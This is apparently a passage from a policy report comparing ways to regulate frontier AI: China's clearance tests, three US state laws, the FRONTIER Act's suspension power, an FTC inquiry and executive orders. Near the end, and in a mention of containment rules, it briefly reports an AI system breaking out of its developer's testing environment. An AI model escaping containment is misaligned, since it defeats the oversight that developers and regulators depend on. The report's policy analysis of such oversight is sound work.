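China's government does require clearance. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The measures took effect on 15 August, four months after the regulator published a draft. Officials wrote them under existing laws on cybersecurity and data, so the measures are more like an American agency rule than a statute.

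A company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. In practice, this covers chatbots for the general public. Officials call the procedure "filing", but a company can't launch until they accept it. Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, once it had clearance.

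A technical standard from February 2024 describes the test, for which the company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. At least 90% of the model's answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The risks include calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy, but none of the tests measures whether the model could hack into a bank.

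The regulator had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024, and Chinese developers still produce the best open-weight models, so requiring clearance before launch doesn't necessarily cripple an industry. But checking a chatbot's answers takes much less skill than measuring how well it can attack a defended network. The system also shows the danger of giving officials the power to withhold approval. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that many of the questions officials asked models were about politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of one company told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process took months.

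The measures do not cover models that a company uses only internally, and they have no specific rule on publishing model weights. These two cases are also among the hardest for an American executive order to reach.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model.

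The table relies mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The date of the Illinois audits comes from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
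| Filing on who owns the company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

None of the three gives officials the power to refuse or delay a release because a model is dangerous. New York came close in June 2025, when its legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to changes that brought it closer to California's law and removed the ban.

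California's law can discourage a release indirectly, by penalizing a large developer that breaks its own published framework. If Larkfield had promised in its framework never to sell a model that could take over a bank's network, selling Osprey would be a violation. But Larkfield can revise its own promise. In the earlier example, releasing early also brought in an extra $4 million a day, which would cover a $1 million penalty in six hours.

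The laws are more useful as a source of information. Trump's officials kept their framework for reviewing frontier models secret. A large developer in California must publish its own framework on its website, where customers and rivals can compare it with what the company does.

### Who can cancel a state law?

Congress can displace state laws, but a president cannot do so by executive order. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws could only direct federal officials to use powers they already had. The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026). That law stays in force unless a court blocks it or the state legislature repeals it.

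Congress has so far declined to use its power to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Eleven months later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with a much narrower ban. It would displace, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI.

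The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the clause would most affect the three frontier laws and expects disputes over where development ends. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one that required a company to retrain its chatbot might not.

Companies want one set of rules, which is reasonable when California gives them 15 days to report an incident that New York and Illinois require them to report within 72 hours. But the public would be worse off if Congress replaced the state laws with weaker duties. The draft legislation would have given developers 15 days to report an incident, five times as long as New York allows.

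### The main federal bills

The draft Great American AI Act would write CAISI into law, authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, and let it pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale allows, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Trump's June order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse it is supposed to run. Congress would still have to provide the $100 million in its yearly spending bills, because an authorisation only sets a ceiling.

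The draft relied on disclosure and outside auditors and seems to have included no power to suspend a model. In July the sponsors introduced a shorter bill that includes this power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed assessor, who would examine both internal use and public releases and report to the Commerce Department at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

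Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. An assessor who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. The suspension would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could also cover development and internal use.

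Under this bill, Lutnick could have blocked access to Fable 5 for Americans as well as foreigners, without having to treat access as an export. But he would have had to describe the danger, set out the criteria for lifting the order, and explain any fix that would remove the risk. A final order would have needed a written factual basis. On the public evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would hardly have met the test. He could also have restricted particular users or uses and let defenders keep their access.

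A statute can be used quickly even if it took a long time to pass. The main danger is that the Secretary, a political appointee, would decide alone, since he would have to consult an Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice.

The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations is also a weakness. The Commerce Department could raise it but not lower it, so if better training methods allowed dangerous models to be built with less computation, only Congress could bring them back under the bill's coverage.

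In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date and welcomed its narrower limits on state laws. After the Hugging Face incident, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests and pushed for a committee vote in September, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). The bill does not seem to have passed either chamber by early December.

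Other bills go further. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying an advanced model. A developer that deployed one without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would also require evaluation before deployment, but it mainly addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending.

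The most restrictive bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. No president could do any of these things by order. The bill's reach would depend heavily on the list of traits, and the libertarian magazine Reason argues that it would criminalise AI that people already use. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

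### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Officials can also review AI companies under a consumer protection law that Congress passed long before language models existed. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told Axios that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

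The law forbids deception as well as unfair practices. A developer that advertised as strong safeguards it knew were weak would be the easier target, because the commission regularly brings cases over false claims. A case against an honest company whose model was too dangerous would be new.

Such an inquiry usually examines what a company has already done. To block a sale before trial, the commission would have to persuade a federal judge that it was likely to win. Its settlements often last 20 years, longer than any president can stay in office. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, so an inquiry may influence developers well before a judge hears a case.

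The Federal Trade Commission is supposed to be somewhat independent of the White House, but Trump dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025. A company that had quarrelled with the president might reasonably wonder whether a subpoena from the commission was retaliation.

### The routes compared

The federal statute in the table is the FRONTIER Act, as if Congress had passed it in the form its sponsors introduced.

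| | Binding executive order | Trade commission case | State laws | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | Fast: the president can sign at once | Slow: lawyers must build a case | Moderate: each legislature must act | Slow to pass, but suspensions take effect on delivery | Slow: five years from proposal to enforcement |
| Durability | Low: a successor can revoke it, as Trump revoked Biden's | High: settlements often last 20 years | Moderate: Congress could displace them | High: only Congress can repeal it | High: repeal needs a new EU law |
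| Legal footing | Weak for domestic sales: no statute clearly fits | Good for false claims, untested for dangerous models | Good: they mostly require disclosure | Strong: Congress grants the power in plain words | Good, apart from the dispute over research |
| Funding | None of its own: agencies use existing money | Shared: the same budget covers every industry | Modest: developers pay the Illinois auditors | Better: developers pay auditors and some fees | Thin: the AI Office has too few staff |
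| Reach | Patchy: export powers need a foreign user | Broad: it covers sales between Americans | Limited: no state can block a dangerous model | Broad: it includes internal use | Broad: it covers any model offered in the EU |
| Transparency | Low: the president can keep the test secret | Mixed: inquiries are private, settlements public | High: developers must publish their frameworks | Fairly high: developers publish redacted audits | Mixed: developers' replies can stay confidential |
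| Risk of misuse | High: one official can act without a hearing | Moderate: a judge decides contested cases | Low: officials have little power to abuse | Moderate: one official decides but must give reasons | Moderate: the Commission both investigates and fines |

China's clearance system would score well on speed and on reach over public chatbots, but poorly on transparency and the risk of misuse, because the regulator sets the test, grades it and can withhold its reasons.

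### Does an order help Congress act or give it an excuse to wait?

Supporters of an order can argue that it would give the public some protection while Congress debates a statute, and that it would show legislators how long tests take and how often models fail them. Staff who had run a year of reviews under an order could start work under a new statute the day it took effect.

Export controls offer a precedent. When the main export statute expired in August 2001, George W. Bush kept the rules in force with an executive order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so companies still needed licences to ship sensitive technology. Congress did not replace the statute until August 2018, when it passed the Export Control Reform Act.

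The same history supports the opposite argument. The president's order kept the system running for seventeen years, which let Congress put off a difficult vote. An order on AI could also delay legislation, because companies could tell legislators that the government already reviews their models, and members who dislike regulation could agree.

Trump's June order doesn't seem to have had that effect yet. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft two days after he signed it, and introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Accidents probably influence Congress more than orders do. Representative Erin Houchin justified the bill by pointing to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*). By September, lawmakers were more willing to regulate but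 unlikely to move quickly, according to McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026).

Congress has less excuse to delay legislation under a voluntary order than under a binding one, because companies may obviously refuse to comply with a voluntary order. A president who issued a binding order could reduce the risk of delay by giving it a fixed end date, as the illustrative order does. Congress would then know when the protection would end, although a president could easily renew the order, as Bush's successors renewed his.

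The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses. Democrats will then control both chambers, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests this could bring a federal standard. Trump could still veto it, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. If he already had a binding order in place, he could more easily argue that the country didn't need a law.
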